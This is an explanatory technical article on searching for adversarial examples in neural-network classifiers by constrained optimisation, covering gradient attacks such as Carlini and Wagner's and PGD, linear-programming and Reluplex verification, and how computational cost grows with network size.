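# Finding adversarial examples by constrained optimisation, and why the cost grows with network size

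## The search for an adversarial example written as an optimisation problem

An adversarial example is an input to a neural network that is very close to a correctly classified input and should get the same label, but gets a different one. In a photograph, for example, small changes to the pixel values, often too small for a person to notice, can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first reporting the effect in image classifiers, in 2013. Researchers have since treated the search for such inputs as a constrained optimisation problem, in which the network's weights stay fixed, the input varies, and a rule limits how far the input may move. Some use this formulation to find an adversarial example, and others use it to prove that none exists within the limit. The computation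 required grows very differently for these two tasks as networks get larger.

### Scores, margins and distances

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. The most common choice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit that computes one such number is called a neuron. The last layer has no ReLU and produces one score per class, called a logit. The classifier picks the class with the highest logit. Many networks then convert the logits into probabilities, but this doesn't change their order, so the logits alone determine the label.

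The margin against a rival class is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival. If a picture of a cat scores 7 for "cat", 5 for "fox" and 1 for "lorry", the margins are 2 against "fox" and 6 against "lorry". The classifier is wrong if any margin drops below zero, so an attack needs to track only the smallest margin, written m(x) for input x. In this example, m(x) is 2. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses the opposite sign, subtracting the correct score from the highest rival score, so a positive value means a successful attack.

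A search can also be targeted, meaning that it looks for an example the network assigns to one chosen wrong class. Carlini and Wagner point out that an untargeted search amounts to running a targeted one for every wrong class and keeping the closest result. This takes a lot of computation when there are many classes, so on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they sampled 100 target classes instead of trying them all.

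"Close" also needs a definition, and it is usually measured with a norm, which reduces a list of changes to a single number. The ℓ0 norm counts how many coordinates changed (for images, how many pixels). The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. In a greyscale image of 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, adding 0.1 to every pixel gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, an ℓ2 distance of 2.8 and an ℓ0 distance of 784. Switching a single pixel from black to white gives 1 in all three. Carlini and Wagner accept that no such measure matches human perception perfectly, and they use all three because earlier work had done so.

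The ℓ∞ norm has a practical advantage for exact solvers because a limit on the ℓ∞ distance can be written as linear inequalities. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) write a limit of ε as one pair of inequalities per coordinate. No coordinate may rise or fall by more than ε, so the allowed inputs form a box.

### The two standard formulations

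An optimisation problem has an objective, which is the quantity to minimise or maximise, and constraints, which are the conditions any answer must meet. The points that meet all the constraints form the feasible set. Given a correctly classified input x, one can search for an altered input x′ in two ways.

**Minimum distance:** minimise ‖x′ − x‖, subject to m(x′) ≤ 0 and x′ being a valid input.

**Fixed budget:** minimise m(x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and x′ being a valid input.

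For images, the validity condition normally requires every pixel to stay between 0 and 1. Without it, a solver could return a picture with negative brightness. Solving the minimum-distance problem gives the minimum distortion, which is the distance from x to its nearest adversarial example. Solving the fixed-budget problem shows whether an adversarial example exists for one value of ε, the perturbation budget. One exists if the smallest margin in the allowed set is negative, and none exists if it is positive. Gradient-based attacks often replace the margin with another loss function, but the structure of the problem is the same.

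Liang and colleagues note that the minimum-distance form is the older of the two. According to *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, it is also the more complex problem, because the solver must find a misclassified input and shrink the change at the same time. Much of the difficulty comes from where the network appears in the problem. In the fixed-budget form, the network is in the objective, and the constraints describe a simple shape, at least for the common norms. When this shape is a box, a search that steps outside it can return by clipping each coordinate. In the minimum-distance form, the network is in a constraint, and no such simple operation returns a point to the set of misclassified inputs. Early attacks therefore moved the constraint into the objective as a penalty.

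The two forms also lead to different summaries of a whole network. Tjeng and colleagues use the mean minimum distortion over a test set and adversarial accuracy, which is the share of test inputs with no adversarial example within ε. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) proposes measuring how often the minimum distortion is at or below a threshold, and its average in those cases. Their threshold was 20 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Together, the two statistics can distinguish a network with many adversarial examples near the threshold from one with few that lie very close to the original images. A single success rate at one ε would hide this difference. Liang and colleagues similarly argue that accuracy at one preset budget is often a bad measure of robustness, and they prefer the distance for each input.

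### A worked example with two inputs

A network small enough to solve by hand shows what these problems look like from the inside. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two neurons. The neurons receive

z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2,

and pass on h1 = max(0, z1) and h2 = max(0, z2). The correct class always scores 2.5. The single rival class scores h1 + h2. Any pair of real numbers is a valid input, and the search starts at (0, 0), where both neurons output zero and the margin is 2.5.

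Each neuron is either on (its input is positive and passes through) or off (its output is zero). Two neurons have four possible combinations of on and off, called activation patterns. Once the pattern is fixed, the formulas no longer contain a max, and the margin is a linear function of x1 and x2. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, x1 and x2 must both lie between −ε and ε, and the four cases are as follows.

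| Pattern | Conditions on the input | Margin | Smallest margin in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x1 | 2.5 − 2ε, wherever x1 = ε |
| Only h1 on | x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 2.5 − 2ε, at (ε, ε) |
| Only h2 on | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − x1 + x2 | 2.5 − 2ε, at (ε, −ε) |
| Both off | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 | 2.5, everywhere |

Every row is a linear program, meaning it has a linear objective and linear constraints. Standard software reliably finds the true optimum of linear programs, even those with many thousands of variables. Bastani and colleagues used this fact to build an approximate method. They searched only the linear region around the starting input, which turns the problem into a linear program but ignores every other region.

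Here the perturbation can reach all four regions, so the exact answer is the smallest entry in the last column, 2.5 − 2ε. At ε = 1 the smallest margin is 0.5, so no adversarial example exists within that budget. The four rows together prove this, and such a proof is called a certificate. At ε = 1.5 the smallest margin is −0.5, attained at the point (1.5, 0), where both neurons output 1.5 and the rival scores 3 against 2.5. The smallest margin reaches zero at ε = 1.25, which is the minimum ℓ∞ distortion.

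The two scores are tied at that distance. Liang and colleagues count a tie as misclassification, whereas Tjeng and colleagues require the rival score to be strictly higher. Under the stricter rule there is no single nearest example, because misclassified points come arbitrarily close to distance 1.25 without reaching it. Bastani and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining the minimum distortion as a limit (an infimum), which is 1.25 under either rule.

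The choice of norm affects which points are nearest. The inputs (1.25, 0) and (1.25, 1.25) both produce a tie, and both lie at ℓ∞ distance 1.25. Their ℓ2 distances are 1.25 and about 1.77. Their ℓ0 distances, which count changed coordinates, are 1 and 2.

A solver for the fixed-budget problem can also find the minimum distortion by binary search, because a larger budget only adds points to the allowed set, so the smallest margin can never rise as ε grows. In the example, suppose the minimum distortion is known to lie between 0 and 2. At the midpoint, ε = 1, the smallest margin is 0.5, so the minimum distortion is above 1. At ε = 1.5 the margin is −0.5, so it is below 1.5. At ε = 1.25 the margin is 0, and since a tie counts as a success, the minimum distortion is at most 1.25. At ε = 1.125 the margin is 0.25, which leaves the interval between 1.125 and 1.25. Each further test halves the interval,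 and ten tests in total narrow it to a width of about 0.002. Conversely, if the minimum distortion is known, comparing it with any budget shows whether an adversarial example exists within that budget.

For this procedure, Tjeng and colleagues require the fixed-budget solver to be able to produce certificates. If the solver missed an example at ε = 1.5 and the failure were counted as proof that none existed, the binary search would move up to the interval between 1.5 and 2 and settle on a distance that is too large.

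### Why a failed search is not a certificate

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Convexity makes linear programs manageable because any point that is better than or equal to its neighbours is then the best overall. The misclassified inputs of the small network do not form a convex set. The rival scores exactly 2.5 at (0, 2.5) and (0, −2.5), enough for a tie, but it scores zero at their midpoint, (0, 0). Bastani and colleagues identify this non-convexity as the central obstacle to computing the minimum distortion. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that the problem is also NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, which means that no known method solves every case in a time bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem.

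Most practical searches are local. They compute the gradient, the direction in which the margin changes fastest, take a small step to lower the margin, return to the allowed set if the step has left it, and repeat. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the small network with a budget of 1.5, a PGD search that starts at (−0.5, 0) never moves, because both neurons are off, the margin is 2.5 at every nearby point, and the gradient is zero. Yet (1.5, 0) is in the box and has a margin of −0.5. Starting from random points helps. The region where both neurons are off fills a quarter of the box, and a search with sensible step sizes that starts in any of the other three regions will succeed. In a network with hundreds of inputs, nobody knows in advance what share of starting points will lead to an adversarial example.

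Stopping the search too early causes a less obvious failure. Liang and colleagues ran two widely used attack algorithms on 88 small colour images from the CIFAR-10 collection and 85 larger photographs, and recorded the step at which each run found its best value. That step varied widely from image to image, and the default limits often ended the search before reaching it. Even limits of 500 and 1,000 steps may have been too low for some images. Bastani and colleagues found a different problem when they retrained a network on adversarial examples from one search algorithm. The new network looked more robust than the old one when measured with that algorithm, but not when measured with their linear-programming method.

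The most direct evidence that a failed search does not prove the absence of adversarial examples comes from networks with such examples planted in them. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to misclassify particular points chosen beforehand, while resisting gradient attacks everywhere else. They then discarded every case in which a stronger attack could still find an adversarial example. This left 206 planted examples that the search had missed. Because these networks are artificial, the result does not show how often ordinary networks hide examples in this way. The benchmark also exposed errors in three established verification programs, which had issued certificates for inputs with a planted example nearby.

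Checking a claimed adversarial example is easier than certifying that the box contains none. The check only requires measuring the example's distance from the original and running it through the network once to read off the scores, whereas a certificate has to cover infinitely many points. An adversarial example gives an upper bound on the minimum distortion, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If a search on the small network finds (1.4, 0), the minimum distortion is at most 1.4, even if the search missed a closer example. A certificate at ε = 1 shows that the minimum distortion is greater than 1.

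Tjeng and colleagues call a method complete if, given enough time, it always either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. Incomplete methods leave some inputs undecided however long they run. Under a time limit the difference is smaller, because a complete method can also leave inputs undecided, though it decides more of them if the limit is longer.

### What "network size" can mean

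The time a solver needs depends on the size of the network, but "size" can mean several quantities that do not change together.

Developers usually quote a network's number of parameters, meaning weights and constants, which can be quite different from its number of neurons. A layer that connects 784 inputs to 500 neurons has 392,500 parameters. A convolutional layer reuses the same few weights at many positions in an image, so one that applies 16 filters of 4 × 4 weights at 14 × 14 positions has 272 parameters and 3,136 neurons. The convolutional layer may therefore be the larger problem for a solver that must handle each ReLU separately.

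Input dimension is the number of values that may change. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the test problems of an annual contest between verification programs, in which input dimension and network size diverge widely. One family of networks has up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. The image classifier VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Each network in ACAS Xu, a set used for aircraft collision avoidance, has 300 neurons, about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The number of inputs that may change also depends on the test problem, and the VGGNet16 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them.

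With few inputs, a solver can cut the box into smaller boxes and examine each one. Dividing each input's range into ten parts gives 100 boxes for two inputs, 100,000 for five, and 10⁷⁸⁴ for a 784-pixel image. This growth is called the curse of dimensionality, and *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives it as the reason for splitting on neurons instead of inputs.

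For methods that split on neurons, the most important count is the number of unstable neurons. A neuron is unstable if its input is negative for some points within the budget and positive for others. A stable neuron stays on or stays off throughout the box, so it needs no case distinction. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) state in *Clip-and-Verify* that a ReLU network with U unstable neurons has up to 2 to the power U activation patterns. Fixing one pattern leaves a convex problem, as in each row of the table above. They mention a network with 6,244 neurons in its three intermediate layers, of which 800 to 1,600, roughly an eighth to a quarter, were unstable. Even 2 to the power 800 has 241 digits, but this is a worst-case count, and good solvers rule out large groups of patterns together.

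Unlike the other measures, this one depends on the starting point and on ε. In the two-input network, both neurons are unstable around (0, 0) for any budget above zero. Around (−3, 0), both stay off for every budget up to 1.5, so the margin is 2.5 throughout the box and the certificate takes one line. Just above 1.5, both become unstable. A network can also become harder to verify without changing its output for any input. ReluSplitter, a tool used to generate one set of problems in the 2026 competition, does this by rewriting a network so that previously stable neurons become unstable.

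## Gradient search with the constraint turned into a penalty, from 2013

Activation patterns play no part in the 2013 method. It treats the network as a function whose slope a computer can calculate at any input, and it follows that slope until the label changes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from the minimum-distance problem, with distance in the ℓ2 norm and a target class t. They judged the exact problem too hard, so they moved the requirement about the label out of the constraints and into the objective:

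**Penalty form:** minimise c · ‖x′ − x‖ + loss(x′, t), subject to x′ being a valid input.

The loss falls as the network gives class t a higher probability. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. The weight c sets how much the loss may rise in exchange for a smaller distance. The only remaining constraint is the range of each pixel, which a box-constrained version of L-BFGS can enforce by keeping every variable within fixed limits. L-BFGS is a standard algorithm that estimates the curvature of the objective from its most recent gradients.

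Nobody knows the right c in advance, so Szegedy and colleagues solved the problem repeatedly for different values. When c is too large, the distance term dominates and the image barely changes. A c that is too small changes the label but alters the image more than necessary. They describe this line search as looking for the smallest c that works, but because c multiplies the distance, the closest example comes from the largest c that still changes the label. The procedure would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but neural networks are not convex, so the result is an approximation.

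The search worked on every network tested, including one with about a billion parameters. One of the smaller networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. An average change of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) was enough to make it misclassify every training image, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Adversarial examples are therefore close to the original images but rare among nearby images, so a search that ignores the gradient is unlikely to find one.

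### A single step

L-BFGS was too slow to run inside a training loop, where each update of the weights would need fresh adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the whole search with one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss for the correct label).

Every pixel moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method.

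The reasoning behind it starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Within an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the most damaging change shifts each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which changes the total by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 784 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the total shifts by 3.9. More inputs give a larger shift for the same ε.

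For logistic regression, which is linear apart from a final conversion into a probability, the single step is the exact solution. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell threes from sevens, and the step raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. For deeper networks the step is only an approximation, but at the same budget it made one misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits. That budget is a quarter of the full brightness range and would be very visible in a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it on the grounds that almost all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper. Because the step takes little computation, it made training on adversarial examples practical. After such training, a larger network of the same kind misclassified 17.9% of the one-step examples.

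### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the slower penalty approach and examined each of its parts. They moved the weight from the distance to f, minimising distance + c · f(x′), so a larger c pushes harder for misclassification. They then compared seven choices of f, each designed to be zero or negative exactly when the network assigns x′ to the target class.

The most effective penalty is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, with negative values replaced by zero. In tests on MNIST with random target classes, it always succeeded, at an average ℓ2 distance of 3.47. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but at an average distance of 4.35. The same difference computed from probabilities instead of logits succeeded in only 44% of cases.

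Carlini and Wagner attribute much of the difference to how the gradient changes along the route from the original image to the adversarial example. The slope of the target class's probability is around one millionth near a confidently classified image and about one half close to the adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the end, when the search should balance small changes in loss against small changes in distance. Logits change almost linearly between the two images, so one value of c can work for the whole route.

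They also tested three ways to keep pixels between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping inside the objective can leave a pixel stuck outside this range, where the gradient is zero. The third method replaces each pixel with ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any real number w, so the search can vary w without a constraint. With the best objectives, the choice among the three methods made little difference to the distances.

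They recommend using the smallest c that produces a successful attack, and find it by a modified binary search. On MNIST, the resulting distance was within 5% of the distance at the best possible c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

The two-input network shows what c does. Its margin is 2.5 − h1 − h2 and the search concerns changes to (0, 0). Let the objective be the squared ℓ2 distance plus c times the positive part of the margin. In the region where both neurons are on, this is

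x1² + x2² + c · max(0, 2.5 − 2x1).

While the margin is positive, the slope in x1 is 2x1 − 2c, so the lowest point is x1 = c, x2 = 0. At c = 1 the search stops at (1, 0) with a margin of 0.5, so the attack fails. At c = 1.25 it reaches (1.25, 0), the adversarial example with the least distortion. Raising c further does not move the solution, because the penalty is zero once the margin reaches zero, but it can make the search overshoot. With c = 10 and a step size of 0.1, plain gradient descent goes from (0.5, 0) to (2.4, 0) in one step, well past the nearest adversarial example.

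The starting region matters as much as c. From a point where both neurons are off, only the distance term has a slope, so the search returns to (0, 0) whatever the value of c. From (0.2, 1), where only h1 is on, a search with small steps moves towards (c/2, c/2) and never crosses into the neighbouring region. It needs c = 2.5 to reach a tie, which it finds at (1.25, 1.25), about 1.77 from the origin instead of 1.25. Carlini and Wagner run their ℓ2 search from several random points near the image to reduce the risk of starting in a bad region.

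The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so following its gradient shrinks the change to one pixel while others grow, and the search oscillates. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold and lower the threshold by a tenth after each success. For ℓ0, they run the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing a pixel that contributes little, until the attack fails.

Their main comparison used 1,000 images from each of three collections. The table gives the average distance of the adversarial examples found, so lower is better. The averages cover only successful attacks, and the success rate is in brackets where it was below 100%.

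| Norm and target class | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, easiest target | Carlini and Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| ℓ2, easiest target | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| ℓ∞, random target | Carlini and Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| ℓ∞, random target | Repeated gradient sign | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| ℓ∞, random target | One-step gradient sign | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
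| ℓ0, random target | Carlini and Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| ℓ0, random target | JSMA, better of two versions | 45 | 58 | none found |

DeepFool treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest class boundary and repeats until the label changes. JSMA picks the most influential pixels, one pair at a time. Carlini and Wagner's attacks had a large advantage over these two, but under ℓ∞ the repeated version of the gradient sign method came close with much less computation. On CIFAR-10 with the easiest target, repeated gradient sign even found closer examples, at an average distance of 0.0078 against 0.0092, although Carlini and Wagner state that their attacks found closer examples throughout.

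The choice of objective also settled a dispute about defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a network in a way that, in these experiments, made its logits nearly a hundred times larger. It had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that the probabilities had moved so close to 0 and 1 that their gradients rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so L-BFGS stopped where it started. L-BFGS worked again with the logit-based objective, and their own attacks succeeded on every image. The distilled networks still had adversarial examples, at only slightly greater distances than in the undefended networks.

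### Projected gradient descent

PGD works on the fixed-budget problem, so it needs no weight c. After each step it must return to the allowed set, and how easy this is depends on the norm. A box only requires clipping. Under an ℓ2 budget, Liang and colleagues clip the pixels to their valid range and then shrink the change to length ε, which gives an allowed point but not always the nearest one. For many other distances, there is no simple formula for returning to the allowed set, and standard PGD does not apply.

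Take the two-input network with ε = 1.5 and start at (0.5, 0.2), where both neurons are on. The margin falls fastest in the direction (2, 0), so a step size of 0.4 leads to (1.3, 0.2). The margin there is −0.1, so the network is already wrong. The next step would reach x1 = 2.1, and clipping brings it back to (1.5, 0.2), where the margin is −0.5, the lowest value in the box.

PGD cannot move from the quarter of the box where both neurons are off, so one random start fails with probability 1/4. Five independent starts all fail about once in a thousand attempts. A few restarts are enough here because the flat region is small. If it covered 99% of the box, all five starts would fail 95% of the time.

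PGD is also sensitive to its step size. Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step size during the run and adds momentum. Versions of APGD make up two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a fixed set that many researchers use as the standard test of a defence. The other two are a minimum-distance attack that repeatedly approximates the class boundary as linear, and a random search that doesn't use gradients.

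### The price of a gradient step

Each step needs one forward pass and one backward pass. The forward pass runs the input through the network to produce the scores. The backward pass applies the chain rule from the scores back through the layers, which gives the gradient with respect to every input at once and takes about as much computation as another forward pass. Estimating the same gradient by nudging one input at a time would take 784 extra forward passes for an MNIST digit and 150,528 for an image given to VGGNet16.

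The arithmetic in each pass is proportional to the size of the network's computation, so doubling the number of equally wide layers roughly doubles the arithmetic per step. The number of unstable neurons makes no difference, because each step uses only the activation pattern at the current point and the search never lists the others. This is why Szegedy and colleagues could attack a billion-parameter network in 2013.

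The user chooses the number of steps. The one-step method takes two passes, and a search with 1,000 steps takes about 2,000. When Carlini and Wagner compared objectives, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or about 400,000 passes for a single image and target class. They report that no attack took more than a few minutes per image. A larger network may need more steps as well as more computation per step, and no general rule predicts the number of steps.

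This search is fast, but it can never prove that no adversarial example exists, however many steps or restarts it uses. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake later used an exact solver to find adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

### Methods that handle the constraint more directly

Searching over c is wasteful because each new value requires another optimisation. Liang and colleagues also point out that a penalty method may return a point that violates the original constraint, in this case an image whose label hasn't changed. Later attacks adjust the balance between distance and misclassification during a single run.

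An augmented Lagrangian method does this with a multiplier, a weight that grows for as long as the constraint remains violated. For the two-input network, with both neurons on and x2 = 0, one version minimises

x1² + λ(2.5 − 2x1) + ½(2.5 − 2x1)²

and then adds the remaining margin to λ. Starting from λ = 0, the solutions are x1 = 0.83, 1.11, 1.20 and 1.23, and each round removes two thirds of the remaining distance to 1.25. The multiplier itself settles at 1.25, the same value that a search over c would have had to discover.

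Decoupled direction and norm, or DDN, uses no penalty. It uses the gradient only to choose the direction of the change, and keeps the length as a separate number. It reduces the length by a small percentage when the current point is adversarial and increases it otherwise. In the two-input network, with 5% adjustments, a successful attack at distance 1.3 leads to a failure at 1.235, then a success at 1.297. The distance stays near the boundary at 1.25, and smaller adjustments bring it closer.

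Liang and colleagues gave the constraints directly to PyGRANSO, a general-purpose solver. PyGRANSO accepts functions with kinks, such as ReLUs and the ℓ∞ norm, as long as they have a gradient almost everywhere. However, it slows down when there are many constraints, and a colour photograph can have more than 150,000 values, each with a lower and an upper limit. They therefore use constraint folding, which replaces each inequality with the amount by which a point violates it, or zero if the point satisfies it, and requires the ℓ2 norm of all these amounts to be zero. For a box from −1 to 1 in two dimensions, the point (1.3, 1.4) violates the limits by 0.3 and 0.4, so the folded violation is 0.5. Folding leaves the set of allowed points unchanged but gives the solver one constraint instead of thousands.

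The method's main advantages are that it handles distances PGD can't, including measures of perceived similarity, and that it has a better rule for stopping. It measures how far the constraints are violated and how close the point is to being stationary, meaning that no small allowed move improves the objective to first order. These measurements are more informative than a fixed number of steps, but they aren't a certificate, because every point inside the flat region of the two-input network is also stationary.

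The method was roughly as strong an attack as APGD. Liang and colleagues measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, robust accuracy was 80.92% under APGD and 80.87% under their method. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, APGD was slightly stronger, at 67.33% against 68.17%. Their method took about ten times as long as APGD on these fixed-budget problems, but on minimum-distance problems it was usually faster than the boundary attack in AutoAttack.

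### Which attack finds the closest examples

New attacks usually come with a comparison that favours them, often because they use more computation than their rivals. *AttackBench* tested 102 implementations and capped every attack at 2,000 passes per image. Its score compares each attack with the closest example that any attack found for each image, and 100% means the attack always matched the best. DDN led under ℓ2 with 92.9% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ attack was among the worst under that norm, at 62.5%, but the cap cut its search over c to a fraction of the usual length. Its ranking therefore reflects its efficiency more than what it can find with unlimited time.

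The original code for the ℓ1 version of APGD scored 90.9%, while a version in another library scored about 26%. The library version ran five random starts by default instead of one and used up its passes before trying smaller budgets. A weak result from an attack may therefore be due more to the attack's settings than to the network under test.

No single attack reached 100%, which suggests combining them. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) chose combinations automatically, adding at each stage whichever attack or extra run gave the most improvement per pass. They built the combinations using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, with total limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. Every ℓ2 combination included ALMA, an augmented Lagrangian attack. DDN was available, but the procedure never selected it. This is consistent with the earlier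 ranking, because a strong attack adds little to a group that already finds the same examples.

The comparison with AutoAttack depends on the norm. At the standard ℓ2 budgets, the combinations were at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 test networks, even with 4,000 passes. On one ImageNet network, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the largest combination. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 percentage points at the standard budget. Scionis and colleagues suggest that ℓ∞ attacks are close to saturation, since researchers have studied that norm most. However, they can measure saturation only against their own collection of attacks, which all follow gradients, so the scores would not reflect adversarial examples that every gradient method misses.

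### Inputs that cannot change gradually

Each pixel in a digital image must take one of 256 brightness levels, but Carlini and Wagner ignore this during the search and round the result. If rounding makes the attack fail, they adjust one pixel value at a time to repair it, which always worked in their experiments. This works because neighbouring brightness levels are nearly identical.

Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, because a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and nothing lies halfway between two of them. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and a backward pass can compute gradients with respect to those numbers. But a small step along a gradient usually leads to a point that corresponds to no token. The gradient is therefore only a rough guide to the effect of replacing a token, and each candidate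 text needs its own forward pass to measure the real effect. The total computation depends on the number of candidates as well as the size of the model. The perturbation budget is also harder to interpret, because replacing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

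## The network itself written as constraints, 2016 and 2017

In 2016 and 2017, several groups wrote the network out as constraints instead of running it on one input after another, as a gradient attack does. The value at every neuron becomes a variable. The solver sets all the variables at once, and the constraints rule out any combination of values that the network could not produce.

For the two-input network from the first section, the variables are the inputs x1 and x2, the values z1 and z2 that reach the neurons, the outputs h1 and h2, and the rival class's score r. The constraints are

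z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, r = h1 + h2, h1 = max(0, z1) and h2 = max(0, z2).

An adversarial example around (0, 0) is any set of values that meets all five constraints, keeps x1 and x2 between −ε and ε, and makes r at least 2.5. The first three constraints are linear. The 2016 and 2017 methods differ mainly in how they handle the last two, which are nonlinear.

### A linear program for one region

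Bastani and colleagues wrote each ReLU as a disjunction, meaning an either-or statement:

(z < 0 and h = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and h = z).

This encoding is exact. Choosing one half for every ReLU fixes the activation pattern and leaves a linear program, but a realistic network has too many patterns to try them all. Bastani and colleagues made the choice only once, by running the network on the starting image and keeping the half that held at each ReLU. The resulting program finds the closest input in the same linear region, by ℓ∞ distance, at which the class ranked second on the starting image scores as high as the class ranked first.

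Discarding halves can only remove inputs from the search, so every solution is a real adversarial example, apart from rounding, and its distance is an upper bound on the minimum distortion. The bound may be far too high, or the program may have no solution. Bastani and colleagues argued that the starting region was still a good place to search, because earlier researchers had attributed adversarial examples to the linear behaviour of networks.

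The two-input network shows both outcomes. At (0, 0) both neurons receive exactly zero, which the disjunction above counts as on. In the region where both are on, r equals 2x1, so the program minimises the largest change subject to 2x1 ≥ 2.5 and correctly returns 1.25. At (−0.1, 0) both neurons are off, and r is zero throughout that region, so the constraint r ≥ 2.5 makes the program infeasible. Yet there is a tie at (1.2, 1.3), a distance of 1.3 away, where h1 is 2.5 and h2 is zero. Infeasibility therefore rules out adversarial examples only in the starting region.

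Even this linear program is large for an image classifier, because every ReLU adds an inequality that keeps the search inside the region. Bastani and colleagues first solved a smaller program with only the equations, then added the inequalities its solution violated and solved again, repeating until none were violated. The final answer is the same as for the full program, because a solution that is best under some of the constraints and violates none of the others is also best under all of them. In the two-input example, the program with only the equations and the distance to minimise returns (0, 0), which violates r ≥ 2.5. With that inequality added, it returns a point with x1 = 1.25, which also satisfies the two region inequalities, so they never need to be added. On a digit classifier, this scheme cut the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds, roughly the time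 L-BFGS needed.

The classifier was a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, and labelled 99.08% of the MNIST test digits correctly. The table gives the share of test images for which each method found an adversarial example within 20 brightness levels out of 255. The second and third networks were retrained twice on adversarial examples from one of the methods.

| Network | Found by L-BFGS | Found by the linear program |
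|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Retrained on L-BFGS examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Retrained on linear-program examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

The linear program found more than five times as many examples as L-BFGS on the original network. It searches only one region per image, so the true share is at least as high. Part of its advantage may come from the choice of norm, because Szegedy and colleagues designed the L-BFGS attack for ℓ2 distance and this comparison measures ℓ∞ distance. The one-step gradient sign method did far worse than either, succeeding on one of 10,000 test images at the same budget.

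On CIFAR-10, Bastani and colleagues tested a 23-layer network with 91.31% accuracy. The program took 10 to 15 seconds per image on an eight-core processor and found adversarial examples within 20 levels for 61.5% of the images, at an average distance of 2.82 levels. Retraining lowered the share to 59.6% and raised the average distance to 3.88. The method could therefore search for adversarial examples in a fairly deep network in 2016, but it could not certify any image whose budget reached beyond one region.

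### Reluplex: repair first, split later

A certificate has to cover every region that the perturbation can reach. SMT solvers decide whether a logical combination of arithmetic constraints can be satisfied, so in principle they can cover these regions by working through the disjunctions case by case. With general-purpose SMT solvers, this was practical only for very small networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built Reluplex, a solver that treats each ReLU as a single constraint and delays splitting it into cases for as long as possible.

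Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a value for every variable. Some variables can move freely, and the equations determine the rest. If a variable is outside its limits, the algorithm moves it back inside and recalculates the variables that depend on it. A variable that the equations determine must first swap roles with a free variable, a step called a pivot. The equations hold throughout, but variables may be outside their limits along the way. The algorithm stops when every variable is within its limits. It also stops when a variable is outside its limits and no free variable can bring it closer without leaving its own, which proves that the constraints contradict each other.

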